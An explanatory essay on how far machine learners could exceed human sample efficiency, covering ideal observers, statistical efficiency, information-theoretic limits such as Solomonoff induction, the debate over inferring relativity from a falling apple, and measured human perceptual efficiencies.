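# How Far Machine Learners Could Exceed Human Sample Efficiency

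## What sample efficiency means and how it is measured

Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance. A sample is one unit of data, such as an observation, a word, a trial in an experiment, or an action with its result. Machine learning researchers use the term for programs, but it applies equally well to people, who are the usual standard of comparison.

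Human learning is a convenient standard for sample efficiency, but not necessarily a limit. The more information people waste from the data they get, the less data a machine could need to match them. If people already use nearly all of that information, no machine can need much less data than they do. The headroom above human learning is the factor by which the data people need could shrink with no loss of performance. A headroom of 10, or one order of magnitude, would mean that a perfect learner could do as well as a person with a tenth of the data.

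The size of that factor matters to people who forecast an AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to far greater ability. Current training methods need a lot of data for each new skill, and collecting it for every job in the economy could take years. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that most of this delay would disappear if AI systems first found a learning method as sample-efficient as the human one. The essay predicts that they will find it during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves algorithms and data, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forecasters often express such progress as growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data.

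Most of these machine learners are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up weighted inputs from the layer before and passes on a result. The weights are most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts a little at a time to reduce errors. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on the gap between human and machine learning, estimates that the largest current models have roughly five trillion parameters.

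The first and largest stage of training a language model is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict text. Developers can forecast the model's error with a scaling law, a fitted formula that uses the model's size and the amount of training data. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. Developers also use this method to train programs to play games and control robots.

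### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance or error against the number of samples seen. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the idea to Hermann Ebbinghaus's 1885 book on memory, which reported how many repetitions a person needed to memorise longer and longer strings of meaningless syllables. Machine-learning researchers usually care instead about performance on examples the learner has not studied. Viering and Loog define the curve as the expected error on new data for each training-set size n, averaged over the training sets of that size that the learner might have drawn. The average is needed because a learner can do better with one set of ten photographs than with another.

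Suppose a person and a program both learn from labelled photographs to tell two similar kinds of mushroom apart. We can compare their sample efficiency by choosing a level of performance, say 75% correct, and counting the photographs each needed to reach it. The choice of level can decide the result, because the learner that needs fewer photographs to reach a low level sometimes needs more to reach a high one.

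In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) ran a similar experiment with computer-generated objects instead of mushrooms. On each trial, a person saw one of two unfamiliar objects for about a fifth of a second, pressed one of two keys and found out whether the choice was right. No image appeared twice. Averaged over 64 pairs of objects, people were right 65% of the time on the second trial, needed about four examples to reach 75%, and ended at 87% on trial 100. Lee and DiCarlo put 2,408 models through the same trials. Each model combined layers from a neural network already trained on photographs with a simple final stage that adjusted to the feedback. Every model did worse than people over the first five trials, but many had matched or overtaken them by the last few. People are therefore the more efficient learners if the target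 is 65% accuracy, but one of the models could reasonably be considered more efficient if the target is 87%.

### The ideal observer

Comparing people with programs shows which needs less data, but not how much data either wastes. Measuring that requires a standard that wastes none, which researchers can calculate for simple tasks. This standard, called an ideal observer, is a hypothetical decision-maker that makes the best possible use of the information in a stimulus, given the task's true statistics.

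Kersten and Mamassian (2009), in *Ideal Observer Theory*, give the example of a lamp with two settings, high and low. An observer gets one reading of the lamp's brightness and has to guess the setting. Brightness fluctuates, so a lamp on low sometimes gives a higher reading than a lamp on high. If both settings are equally common, the best rule is to choose the setting under which the reading is more probable. If the high setting is more common, the best rule is to guess "high" for somewhat dimmer readings too. The prior here is how common each setting is. More generally, it is what a learner knows or assumes before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the reading. The probability of a setting given the reading is proportional to the setting's prior probability times the probability of that reading under that setting.

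An ideal observer still makes mistakes, because some readings are misleading. But no one with the same information can do better on average, so Gold, Abbey and colleagues (2009), in *Ideal Observers and Efficiency*, call its performance "a strict upper bound". Calculating that bound requires knowing the true statistics of the task. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows them exactly because they designed the stimuli. For natural scenes, Kersten and Mamassian point out that checking the assumed prior against the world can be a significant problem in itself. For a task like learning English, nobody can specify the ideal observer.

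### From sensitivity to sample counts

Statistical efficiency is the share of the available data that an ideal observer would need to match the performance of the observer being tested. It runs from 0 to 1. *Human efficiency for recognizing 3D objects in luminance noise* (Tjan, Braje and colleagues, 1995) credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with introducing the concept in 1925, and Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall with defining it for signal detection in 1958.

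Experimenters often measure a threshold instead of counting samples. A threshold is the weakest signal with which an observer reaches some fixed accuracy, and statistical efficiency is the squared ratio of the ideal threshold to the human one. An experiment by Legge, Gu and Luebker (1989), in *Efficiency of graphical perception*, makes it easy to see why this is a ratio of sample counts. They drew two sets of N values from two bell curves (Gaussian distributions) with the same spread σ and with means a distance Δ apart, displayed both sets, and asked which had come from the curve with the higher mean. The best strategy is to average each set and pick the larger average. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so if the values are independent, the noise shrinks with the square root of N. Sensitivity, written d′, is the size of the difference relative to the noise. For the ideal observer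 it is

d′(ideal) = √N × Δ/σ

Now take a person who looks at the same N values and achieves a lower sensitivity, d′(person). An ideal observer would match that with some smaller number of values n, where √n × Δ/σ = d′(person). Dividing this equation by the one above and squaring gives

n/N = (d′(person) / d′(ideal))²

which is the statistical efficiency. A person with half the ideal sensitivity has an efficiency of 25%. Where the person used 20 values, the ideal observer would have needed five, so the person needs four times the data for the same result. Headroom is 1 divided by efficiency, here 4.

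Efficiency can also be calculated from thresholds, with the same result. At a fixed accuracy, the smallest difference the ideal observer can detect is d′ × σ/√N, so the squared threshold is proportional to 1/N. In Legge and colleagues' task, with five values per set and a target of 75% correct, the ideal threshold is about 0.42σ. A person who needed a difference about twice as large, 0.85σ, would again have an efficiency of 25%.

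The person could match the ideal observer by looking at four times as many values only if efficiency stays constant as the number of values grows. When Legge and colleagues flashed the values as columns of digits for 0.3 seconds, efficiency fell roughly in inverse proportion to N, so the extra numbers hardly helped, probably because viewers had no time to read them. An ideal observer, however, could match whatever a person achieves with N samples by using a number of samples equal to N multiplied by the efficiency. The squaring also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and with other kinds of noise one may have to count samples instead.

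The same measure works for machines. In the standard acoustical definition, ASA Standards' *efficiency (of a detector)*, the detector may be a person "or any other decision-making creature or device". *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* describes such a test, in which 18 neural networks and five ideal observers classified photographs in noise.

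### Adding learning to the ideal

The ideal observer of the lamp has complete statistics from the start, so it has nothing to learn. An ideal learner is an ideal observer that also updates by Bayes' theorem from one trial to the next. Trenti, Barraza and Eckstein (2010), in *Learning motion*, built one for a task with four patches of moving dots, each drifting in a different compass direction. In three patches the dots moved at a medium speed. In the fourth, the target, they moved a little faster or slower, and the viewer had to say which. The target kept the same direction for four trials, but nobody told the viewer which one. After each answer, the screen showed where the target had been.

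The ideal learner starts with equal weight on all four directions. After each trial, it calculates how probable the movements of the dots at the revealed location would be under each direction, and multiplies each direction's weight by the corresponding probability. Nearly all its improvement comes between the first trial and the second. From then on, the correct direction has so much of the weight that the other three patches add little noise to the judgement.

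Trenti and colleagues found that the viewers' accuracy rose over the four trials while their statistical efficiency fell, because the ideal learner improved more than they did. A separate measure, learning efficiency, is the benefit an observer gets from earlier trials as a percentage of the benefit the ideal learner gets. It distinguishes slow learning from other limitations, such as poor perception of speed. Because it compares benefits rather than sample counts, a learning efficiency of 10% does not mean that the ideal learner needs a tenth as many samples.

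### What the learner already knows

The mushroom example leaves open what the two learners bring to the task, and the answer changes the comparison completely.

The comparison could have both the person and the machine learn from scratch. A neural network can do this because its parameters begin as random numbers. It may need thousands of labelled photographs, and it uses many of them to learn what edges and textures look like. An adult cannot start from scratch, and the nearest human equivalent is learning from birth, so a fair count for the person would include years of visual experience.

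More often, people mean learning a new task with prior knowledge. For example, an adult with decades of visual experience and a program already trained on a huge number of other images might each get a handful of mushroom photographs to learn from. The program may adjust its parameters, or it may use in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to examples in its input without changing its parameters. Forethought judges that in-context learning is already much more sample-efficient than training from scratch.

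The person and the program could also both know the two mushrooms thoroughly and be tested on a single dim, grainy photograph. This task requires inference from one stimulus, with no learning, and the samples are the pixels in the image. Many measured human efficiencies come from tasks like this, and they range from a few percent to well over half.

In an invented example, the program needs 5,000 photographs from scratch or 20 after training on other images, while the adult needs five. The adult is then ahead by a factor of 1,000 or 4, depending on whether the program starts from scratch. If the adult also needs twice the ideal contrast to name the mushroom in the grainy photograph, the headroom above human perception is a factor of 4. A machine could in principle name it with a quarter of the image samples, but this doesn't imply that it could learn the two kinds of mushroom from a quarter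 of the photographs.

Published comparisons switch between these meanings. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* (Qiu and Leong, 2026) begins by contrasting infants who learn a word from a single exposure with machine-learning algorithms that need hundreds to thousands of data points. But the infants have already spent months seeing and hearing, and an untrained algorithm has no such experience.

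### What counts as one sample

The size of the gap depends on the unit as much as on the starting point. *The data black hole at the center of AI* puts the language a person takes in by adulthood at about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), against tens to hundreds of trillions for a leading model, a gap of close to a millionfold. Counting all other sensory input raises the essay's human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens and shrinks the gap to roughly a thousandfold. The human total for driving also depends on what is counted. In the essay's example, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, after 16 years of watching things move. At 16 waking hours a day, those years come to some 93,000 hours, so including them multiplies the human total by more than 4,000.

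For a learner that acts, the natural unit is an action. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive tasks, counts all the actions a program takes on first exposure, including those it takes to work out the goal. It then divides a human baseline by this count and squares the result, so a program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% on that level. A statistical efficiency of 25% would instead mean needing four times as many samples. The square in statistical efficiency follows from the way noise averages out, whereas the square in *ARC-AGI-3* is a scoring choice.

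Samples are harder to count when a model generates some of the training data. An agent may practise or plan in a world model, which is a learned simulator of an environment, and a language model may train on text that another model wrote. Forethought counts only real-world data, so under its definition a program can become more sample-efficient just by using more computation on each observation.

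Even when researchers carefully match the conditions for people and machines, differences in training remain. Qiu and Leong tried to make a "species-fair" comparison, the psychologist Chaz Firestone's term for one that puts similar constraints on both. Twenty-four children aged five to seven saw six pairs of novel objects and then picked out new members of the category. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six of the pairs. A neural network trained on the same kinds of pairs with the same numbers of labels. But each child saw a pair only once, for six seconds, while the network went over its training images 200 times. The network also received a signal indicating whether the two objects in each unlabelled pair belonged together, which the children did not.

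With one label and pairs that were easy to compare, the children scored 100% and the network 53%, close to guessing, when shape defined the category. When size defined it, the children scored 69% and the network 91%. A child's expectation that shape matters is a prior, and it reduces the number of examples needed only when it fits the task. *Feature blindness* reports a similar split: people learned new categories by shape, a neural network learned them by the most predictive of the other features, and an ideal inference model tracked both.

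## The most that a given amount of data can reveal

An ideal observer sets the limit for one laboratory task at a time. Probability theory also gives more general limits, which hold for any learner, however much computing power it has. Some of these limits are no higher than what a person can achieve with pencil and paper, while others are far higher.

### Telling two coins apart

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and a learner has to find out which. The sample here is one flip. Bayes' theorem is easiest to use in its log-odds form, where the odds are the probability that the coin is biased divided by the probability that it is fair:

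log(odds after the flips) = log(odds before) + the sum, over all flips, of log(P(flip if biased) / P(flip if fair))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit of evidence is the bit, and one bit doubles the odds. Heads adds log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits, in favour of the biased coin, and tails subtracts 0.32 bits. On average, each flip adds 0.029 bits in favour of the biased coin if the coin is biased, and subtracts about the same amount if it is fair. These averages depend only on the two hypotheses, so a better learner cannot raise them.

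Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 6.6 bits, or about 230 flips at the average rate. But some runs of flips are misleading, and a learner who always stopped at 230 and chose the likelier coin would be wrong about 6% of the time. Getting the error rate down to 1% takes more flips. The best rule is, very nearly, to choose "biased" if more than 55% of the flips are heads. In the normal approximation, which treats the share of heads as following a bell curve, that share has a standard deviation of about 0.4975/√n after n flips. For an error rate of 1%, the cutoff must lie 2.326 standard deviations from the share expected of each coin:

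2.326 × 0.4975/√n = 0.05, so n ≈ 535

No analysis of 535 flips can do better, because the order of the flips adds no information about the coin beyond the number of heads. The figure of 535 assumes the learner fixes the number of flips in advance. A learner who stops as soon as the odds reach 99 to 1 in either direction needs about 220 flips on average for the same error rate, which is the lowest average any stopping rule can achieve.

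The number of samples needed to tell two hypotheses apart rises steeply as the hypotheses get closer. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 54,000 flips, a hundred times as many as when the second coin lands heads 60% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) gives a formula for the number needed for any two distributions, accurate up to a constant factor. It depends only on the distance between the distributions, the prior and the tolerated error. A person can count heads as well as any machine, so the headroom on the coin task is 1.

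### More hypotheses, more parameters

Most learning involves more than two possibilities. If 2ᵏ hypotheses are equally likely, identifying the right one with certainty takes k bits of information. In the game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit, so twenty answers can single out one object from at most 2²⁰, or about a million.

A learner that tolerates some errors can manage with slightly less. The limit in that case is Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, present as a bound on every possible algorithm. If the data carry I bits of information about which hypothesis is right, then

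probability of error ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/k

To identify one of a million objects with an error rate of 10%, the player needs answers that carry at least 17 bits of information about the object. If the person answering gets one question in ten wrong, at random, each yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the player needs at least 32 questions. More computing power cannot lower this minimum, because processing the answers cannot add information about the object. Choosing good questions can bring the player closer to 0.53 bits per answer, but not above it.

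The figure of k bits applies when all the hypotheses start equally likely. If a player already knows that the object is among a particular thousand, ten bits are enough. A good prior therefore reduces the data a learner needs, and people get their priors from evolution and childhood.

Many quantities, such as the bias of an unknown coin, can take any value in a range. Learning k parameters of this kind from n samples costs about

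(k/2) × log₂ n bits

where k now counts parameters. The cost is the extra loss, summed over all n samples, compared with a predictor that knew the true parameters from the start. A predictor's loss on one sample is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The formula has a simple explanation. Random error in an estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so n samples can distinguish about √n values of each parameter, and picking out one of √n values takes half of log₂ n bits. For one coin of unknown bias, the cost is about 5 bits over the first thousand flips and only half a bit over the next thousand. To bring the extra loss per sample down to a given level, a learner needs samples in proportion to the number of parameters.

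*Predictability, complexity and learning* credits the general proof to Jorma Rissanen in 1984 and to Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron in 1990. No method has a lower loss on average, except in special cases, such as when a learner happens to assume the right values, as *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* explains.

The formula does not apply to neural networks, because it assumes that each setting of the parameters produces different predictions. In a neural network, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. With five trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of text, the formula would give an extra loss of more than two bits per token, enough to make very large networks look hopeless. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove a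 version for models in which different settings can produce the same predictions, with the learning coefficient λ in place of k/2. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is smaller than k/2 whenever a whole curve or surface of parameter settings fits equally well.

The true λ of a large language model is unknown, but Urdshals and colleagues estimated it for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimate were harder to compress, as the theory predicts. They also cite an earlier finding that adjusting just 200 numbers was enough to teach a new task to an already trained language model with 335 million parameters, with 90% of the performance that came from adjusting every parameter. The number of parameters can therefore greatly overstate how much data a network needs. However, the theory describes a Bayesian learner, and whether it also describes the solutions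 that ordinary training finds is an open problem, according to *Math for AI safety*.

### Learning with every possible hypothesis

All these limits assume that someone has already supplied the right set of hypotheses. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prediction method that does not need such a set. It considers every program that could generate the data, including programs that use random numbers, and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Bayes' theorem then shifts the weight towards the programs that predict well. The method's forecast is the weighted average of all the programs' forecasts.

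Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes how the data really arise. That program has a weight of at least 2^−K in the average, so the method always gives the observed data at least 2^−K times the probability that the program gives them. Taking logarithms shows that the method's total loss exceeds the program's by at most K bits, even on an infinitely long sequence. The total expected squared error of the method's probabilities is therefore at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69K. If a 1,000-bit program generates a fixed sequence of zeros and ones, the method can make at most 1,000 fifty-fifty guesses about it, because each one adds one bit to its loss.

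The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs, since a sequence can follow a simple pattern for a long time and then change. It also applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a complex image, with K of about a million, that repeats forever. The bound at the start is about a million bits, but after the image has appeared once, almost nothing is left to learn. For a learner with experience, the relevant number is the length of the shortest program that can use everything already seen.

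Solomonoff's method has assumptions too. The process behind the data must be computable, an assumption that Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls a stance that is hard to evaluate. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Rathmanner and Hutter consider this a minor problem because any natural programming language can imitate another with a short translation program, though they concede that "natural" has no rigorous definition. Sterkenburg takes the problem more seriously because the probabilities of a given sequence under two languages can differ by any factor. The choice of language matters little after a vast amount of data, but sample efficiency is about small amounts, where that choice acts as a prior like any other.

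No computer can run the method, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce the observed data. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all. Sterkenburg gives another argument, adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which rules out any computable substitute. Suppose that a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence of 0s and 1s by running the predictor at each step and choosing a symbol to which it assigns a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

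Approximations are possible, and Rathmanner and Hutter compare the ideal to perfect chess, which is also out of reach but still useful as a standard. How good an approximation is depends on the environment. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) consider a predictor whose average loss exceeds the ideal by a small amount η. The additional squared error, averaged over environments by prior weight, is at most a constant times η. In a single environment of complexity K, however, it can grow in proportion to η × 2^K. If K is 30 and η is a millionth of a bit, that product is above 1,000. A machine could therefore be close to the ideal in nearly every environment it meets but very inefficient in a rare, complex one.

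### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes the best-known claim about how far these ideals exceed human ability. In the story, the stars begin to flicker in a coded pattern, and a civilisation with an average IQ of 140 spends decades working out the physics of the senders' universe from a few million bits. Yudkowsky then argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in his sensory data. He writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, although "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". At least three frames are needed to show acceleration.

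We can test the claim with the same arithmetic we used for the coins. Over a fall of one metre, general relativity changes the predicted motion by about one part in 10¹⁶. (This is gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, h the height and c the speed of light.) The apple would end up about 10⁻¹⁶ metres from where Newton's theory puts it, which is much less than the width of a proton. If the webcam can locate the apple to within a millimetre, choosing between the theories with an error rate of 1% would take about 2 × 10²⁷ frames, even if we ignore air resistance. Three frames of the apple's motion therefore provide essentially no evidence, so the odds between the theories stay where the prior put them. If general relativity took 100 more bits to write down than Newton's theory, Solomonoff's weights would put those odds at about 10³⁰ to 1 against general relativity.

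Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on what it means to think of a theory. Solomonoff's ideal learner includes every computable theory among its hypotheses before it sees the first frame, general relativity among them, so the claim is trivially true for that learner. A real machine can hold only a limited number of hypotheses, so coming up with general relativity would be impressive, but it would be a feat of mathematics, which needs computing power rather than frames. The apple's motion would be almost no help in establishing that the theory is true.

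The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal criticised the claim in a 2023 essay, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The essay interprets Yudkowsky as saying that the machine would give relativity a decently high probability, which is more than he wrote. Its arguments against that stronger claim are convincing. Even Newton's law of gravity is hard to infer from the frames. Two apples side by side fall at the same rate, and they do not visibly move towards each other because the pull between them is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. To explain the fall by mutual attraction, the machine would have to assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A constant downward acceleration explains the same frames more simply.

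The essay also shows pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both came from graphics software that used neither theory of gravity. A machine that saw only those pictures would also have to consider worlds that follow neither theory. The evidence that distinguished Einstein's theory from Newton's came from astronomy. Newton's theory, for example, gets the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by about 43 arcseconds per century.

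The best reply comes from a commenter on the essay, who argues that Newton's theory shouldn't be treated as the default. Both theories predict what the webcam records, so the choice between them depends on simplicity, and a mind fluent in the geometry of curved spaces might find Einstein's equations about as simple as Newton's. titotal replies that relativity was the natural extension of what physicists knew in Einstein's day, including the laws of electromagnetism, but doubts that it would look simplest to a machine with three pictures. The commenter does not defend the three-frame claim itself.

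Other commenters disagree about how many bits the machine would need. One estimates that the basic laws of physics fit into less than a kilobyte of code, while the pictures hold megabytes. Another points out that the machine must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more bits than the laws. But neither figure should be compared with the size of the file, because data help to choose between theories only where the theories predict different data, and most of those megabytes describe the apple's skin and the light on it. Yudkowsky accepts this principle in the story, writing that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The light might in principle reveal something about electromagnetism, and through it relativity, but titotal notes that a webcam reduces the whole spectrum to three numbers per pixel.

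A second critic grants that the frames might contain enough information but argues that no machine could extract it. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a few hundred cities. A map determines the answer, but checking every route would take longer than the age of the universe. The essay argues that discovering physics also takes many steps, each building on earlier ones, so a mind that starts with no knowledge cannot skip ahead. Any built-in knowledge that let it skip steps would have to come from somewhere.

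This is a good reason to doubt that a machine will ever reach Solomonoff's ideal, but it gives no estimate of how close people are to what is feasible. The author says in the comments that either a small or a large gap would be unsurprising. Yudkowsky is also doubtful about machines, and would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its sensory data efficiently.

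### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even a learner that knows the exact laws can forecast only so far ahead. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every D days. If the first measurements have an error ε, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, it remains useful for

T = D × log₂(Δ/ε) days

The accuracy of the measurements appears only inside the logarithm. If D is two days, measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by 6.6 days, and another tenfold improvement adds only 6.6 more. Getting each tenfold improvement by averaging independent readings takes a hundred times as many readings. More generally, Sotala (2016) says in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* that for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead takes exponentially more measurements.

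Sotala disputes some writers' conclusion that intelligence far above ours would be of limited use in an unpredictable world. He argues that a limit on prediction does not show that people are near it. In a forecasting tournament on world events, the best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were at 100 days. However, a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala quotes, attribute this to the task rather than the experts, because history on that scale is too complex to predict. If they are right, more intelligence would improve forecasts over months much more than those over decades.

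## How much of the available information human perception uses

Researchers can calculate an ideal observer for seeing and hearing. They have measured human efficiency at about 70% down to about 1%, on tasks from spotting a few faint stripes to reading a word. The samples here are the pixels, dots or sounds in a single stimulus. Nobody can calculate an ideal observer for world politics, so nobody knows how much of the available evidence even the best forecasters fail to use.

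### Measuring efficiency with noise

An ideal observer would never misidentify an object in a noise-free image, however faint the object, so experimenters add noise of a known strength to allow a useful comparison with people. Tjan and colleagues did this with computer images of a wedge, cone, cylinder and pyramid, each drawn from eight viewpoints. On each trial, one of the 32 images appeared for a second under random speckle, like television static, and the viewer pressed one of four buttons to name the object.

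To find the viewer's threshold, the experimenters lowered the contrast after three correct answers and raised it after each mistake. This procedure converges on the contrast at which the viewer is right 79% of the time. They then refined the estimate with 600 more trials at fixed contrasts.

The ideal observer is a computer program that knows all 32 images and the strength of the noise. It compares the noisy image R with a clean copy T of each known image, pixel by pixel. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the probability of seeing R when T lies underneath is proportional to

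exp(−‖R − T‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖R − T‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. The program adds up these values over the eight views of each object and chooses the object with the largest total. Tjan and colleagues ran it on simulated trials at different contrasts until they found the one at which it, too, was right 79% of the time.

The human contrast thresholds were about three to six times the ideal ones. Efficiency, the squared ratio of the ideal threshold to the human one, ranged from 2.6% to 8.4%, depending on the viewer and the style of drawing. Lack of practice cannot explain such low numbers, because both viewers were study authors who had helped make the images.

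### Internal noise and unused information

People can fall short of the ideal because their nervous system adds random errors or because they ignore part of the stimulus. Legge, Kersten and Burgess (1987), in *Contrast discrimination in noise*, call these internal noise and suboptimal sampling. Researchers can distinguish the two by repeating the experiment with different amounts of noise added to the stimulus.

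For this purpose, researchers express the threshold as energy, which is the squared contrast added up over the image. The ideal observer's threshold energy is proportional to the added noise N, so twice the noise requires twice the energy. People's thresholds also lie close to a straight line, but a steeper one that does not pass through zero:

E(ideal) = c × N

E(person) = (c/s) × (N + N₀)

Here c is a constant that depends on the task, and N₀ is the internal noise, expressed as the amount of added noise that would do the same damage. The sampling efficiency, s, is the share of the stimulus that the person would be using if they used that share perfectly. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the statistical efficiency:

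efficiency = s × N / (N + N₀)

Suppose a viewer has a sampling efficiency of 50% and an internal noise of 1 unit. With 1 unit of added noise, the viewer's efficiency is 25%. With 9 units it is 45%, because the added noise is now much larger than the internal noise. In Tjan and colleagues' experiment, the strongest added noise was also much larger than the internal noise, but efficiency was still below 10%, so most of the loss must have come from something other than internal noise.

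Legge and colleagues found both kinds of loss when viewers compared the means of two sets of values. With columns of digits, internal noise was close to zero, but the slope of the line was five to six times the ideal. The viewers used the few numbers they had time to read almost perfectly and missed the rest. With values shown as bars of different brightness, internal noise was substantial. With scatter plots, both the slope and the internal noise were close to ideal.

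The method cannot easily distinguish ignoring part of the image from internal noise that grows with the strength of the stimulus, including the added noise, because both make the line steeper. Conrey and Gold (2009) suspected such internal noise when they compared several kinds of added noise. People recognised striped patches and 3-D objects most efficiently in coarse, blotchy noise, less efficiently in white noise, which contains coarse and fine variations equally, and least efficiently in fine-grained noise. A person's measured efficiency is therefore specific to the task and the kind of noise.

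### From stripes to words

People come closest to ideal performance with simple patterns. In 1981 Arthur Burgess and colleagues reported a sampling efficiency of about 70% for detecting a few stripes in noise. This figure excludes the effect of internal noise, so the full headroom was at least a factor of 1.4.

Efficiency is nearly as high for scatter plots, at about 60%, and Legge and colleagues found that people judged which set of dots was more spread out as efficiently as they judged which had the higher mean. A good shortcut can use most of the information in a simple display without using every dot. In computer simulations, an observer that compared only the medians of two large sets had an efficiency of 64%. An observer that judged spread only by the distance between the highest and lowest dots reached 85% with sets of 11, and people's efficiency rose and fell with the number of dots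 in a similar way.

Horace Barlow measured how well people detect mirror symmetry in otherwise random dots. Legge and colleagues cite an efficiency of 25% from his 1979 experiments with B. C. Reeves, while *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* (1980) gives "up to 50 %". The higher figure is his best result rather than a typical one. Together, the two figures put the headroom for symmetry between a factor of 2 and a factor of 4.

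Efficiency is lower for letters. Tjan and colleagues measured 12% to 16% for ordinary capitals, in line with earlier work by Denis Pelli's group. Parish and Sperling (1991) obtained as much as 42% by filtering both the letters and the noise so that only fairly coarse detail remained. Their result suggested that people might be inefficient with solid objects because they use fine detail poorly, which Braje, Tjan and Legge (1995) tested in *Human efficiency for recognizing and detecting low-pass filtered objects*. Removing the fine detail from images of objects did not improve efficiency.

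Measured efficiency is lowest for stimuli with many parts. Harris and Parker, in *Efficiency of stereopsis in random-dot stereograms*, tested how well people detect a step in depth from the slight differences between the two eyes' images. Efficiency was about 20% with fewer than 30 dots and fell to 2% or less with larger numbers of dots, almost entirely because people left information unused. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, found a similar drop in vision and hearing. People are about 20% efficient at detecting a short tone or a small striped patch, but roughly 1% efficient at identifying a four-letter word, printed or spoken.

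| Task | Source | Efficiency | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a few stripes in noise | Burgess and colleagues | about 70% (sampling efficiency) | at least 1.4 |
| Comparing the means of two scatter plots | Legge and colleagues | about 60% | 1.7 |
| Detecting mirror symmetry in dots | Barlow and Reeves; *The absolute efficiency of perceptual decisions* | 25% to 50% | 2 to 4 |
| Identifying filtered letters, at best | Parish and Sperling | 42% | 2.4 |
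| Detecting a short tone or striped patch | Dubois and colleagues | about 20% | 5 |
| Seeing a step in depth, from few to many dots | Harris and Parker | 20% to 2% | 5 to 50 |
| Identifying ordinary capital letters | Tjan and colleagues | 12% to 16% | 6 to 8 |
| Naming solid objects | Tjan and colleagues | 2.7% to 7.8% | 13 to 37 |
| Identifying a four-letter word | Dubois and colleagues | about 1% | about 100 |

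The range for solid objects runs from the average for line drawings (2.7%) to the average for small silhouettes (7.8%). Line drawings gave the ideal observer more information than any other style, including shaded images, but people did not use the extra information.

### Why complex stimuli are harder

An ideal observer needs the same total energy to identify a long word as a short one, if the number of possible words is the same. It compares the whole image with each candidate, so faint evidence from every part adds up. People seem to detect the parts separately and then combine them, so a part too faint to detect on its own contributes little, even if ten such parts together would be enough to identify the word.

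Dubois and colleagues express this in a formula. If η₁ is the efficiency for a single feature, such as one stroke of a letter, then the efficiency for an object with n features is

η = η₁ × n^(k − 1)

where k is 1 if the observer combines the features perfectly and 0 if combining them brings no benefit. For the letters of a printed word, k is about 0.1, so making a word four times as long cuts efficiency to 29% of what it was. For the syllables of a spoken word, k is about 0.6, and the same change leaves 57%.

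Letters and words can be compared by their complexity, defined as the squared length of the outline divided by the area of the ink. Across 13 traditional fonts and alphabets, and words of up to 17 letters, efficiency fell almost in inverse proportion to complexity.

But the brain can combine evidence well in some circumstances. When ten people saw and heard the same word at the same time, with separate visual and auditory noise, k was about 0.75. Dubois and colleagues then surveyed 23 papers and found that k averaged 0.89 when people perceived the two cues as aspects of one object, such as the sight and feel of a bar, and 0.37 when they perceived them as separate things, such as neighbouring letters. The difference is suggestive, but most of the papers did not report whether people perceived one thing or two, so Dubois and colleagues had to guess.

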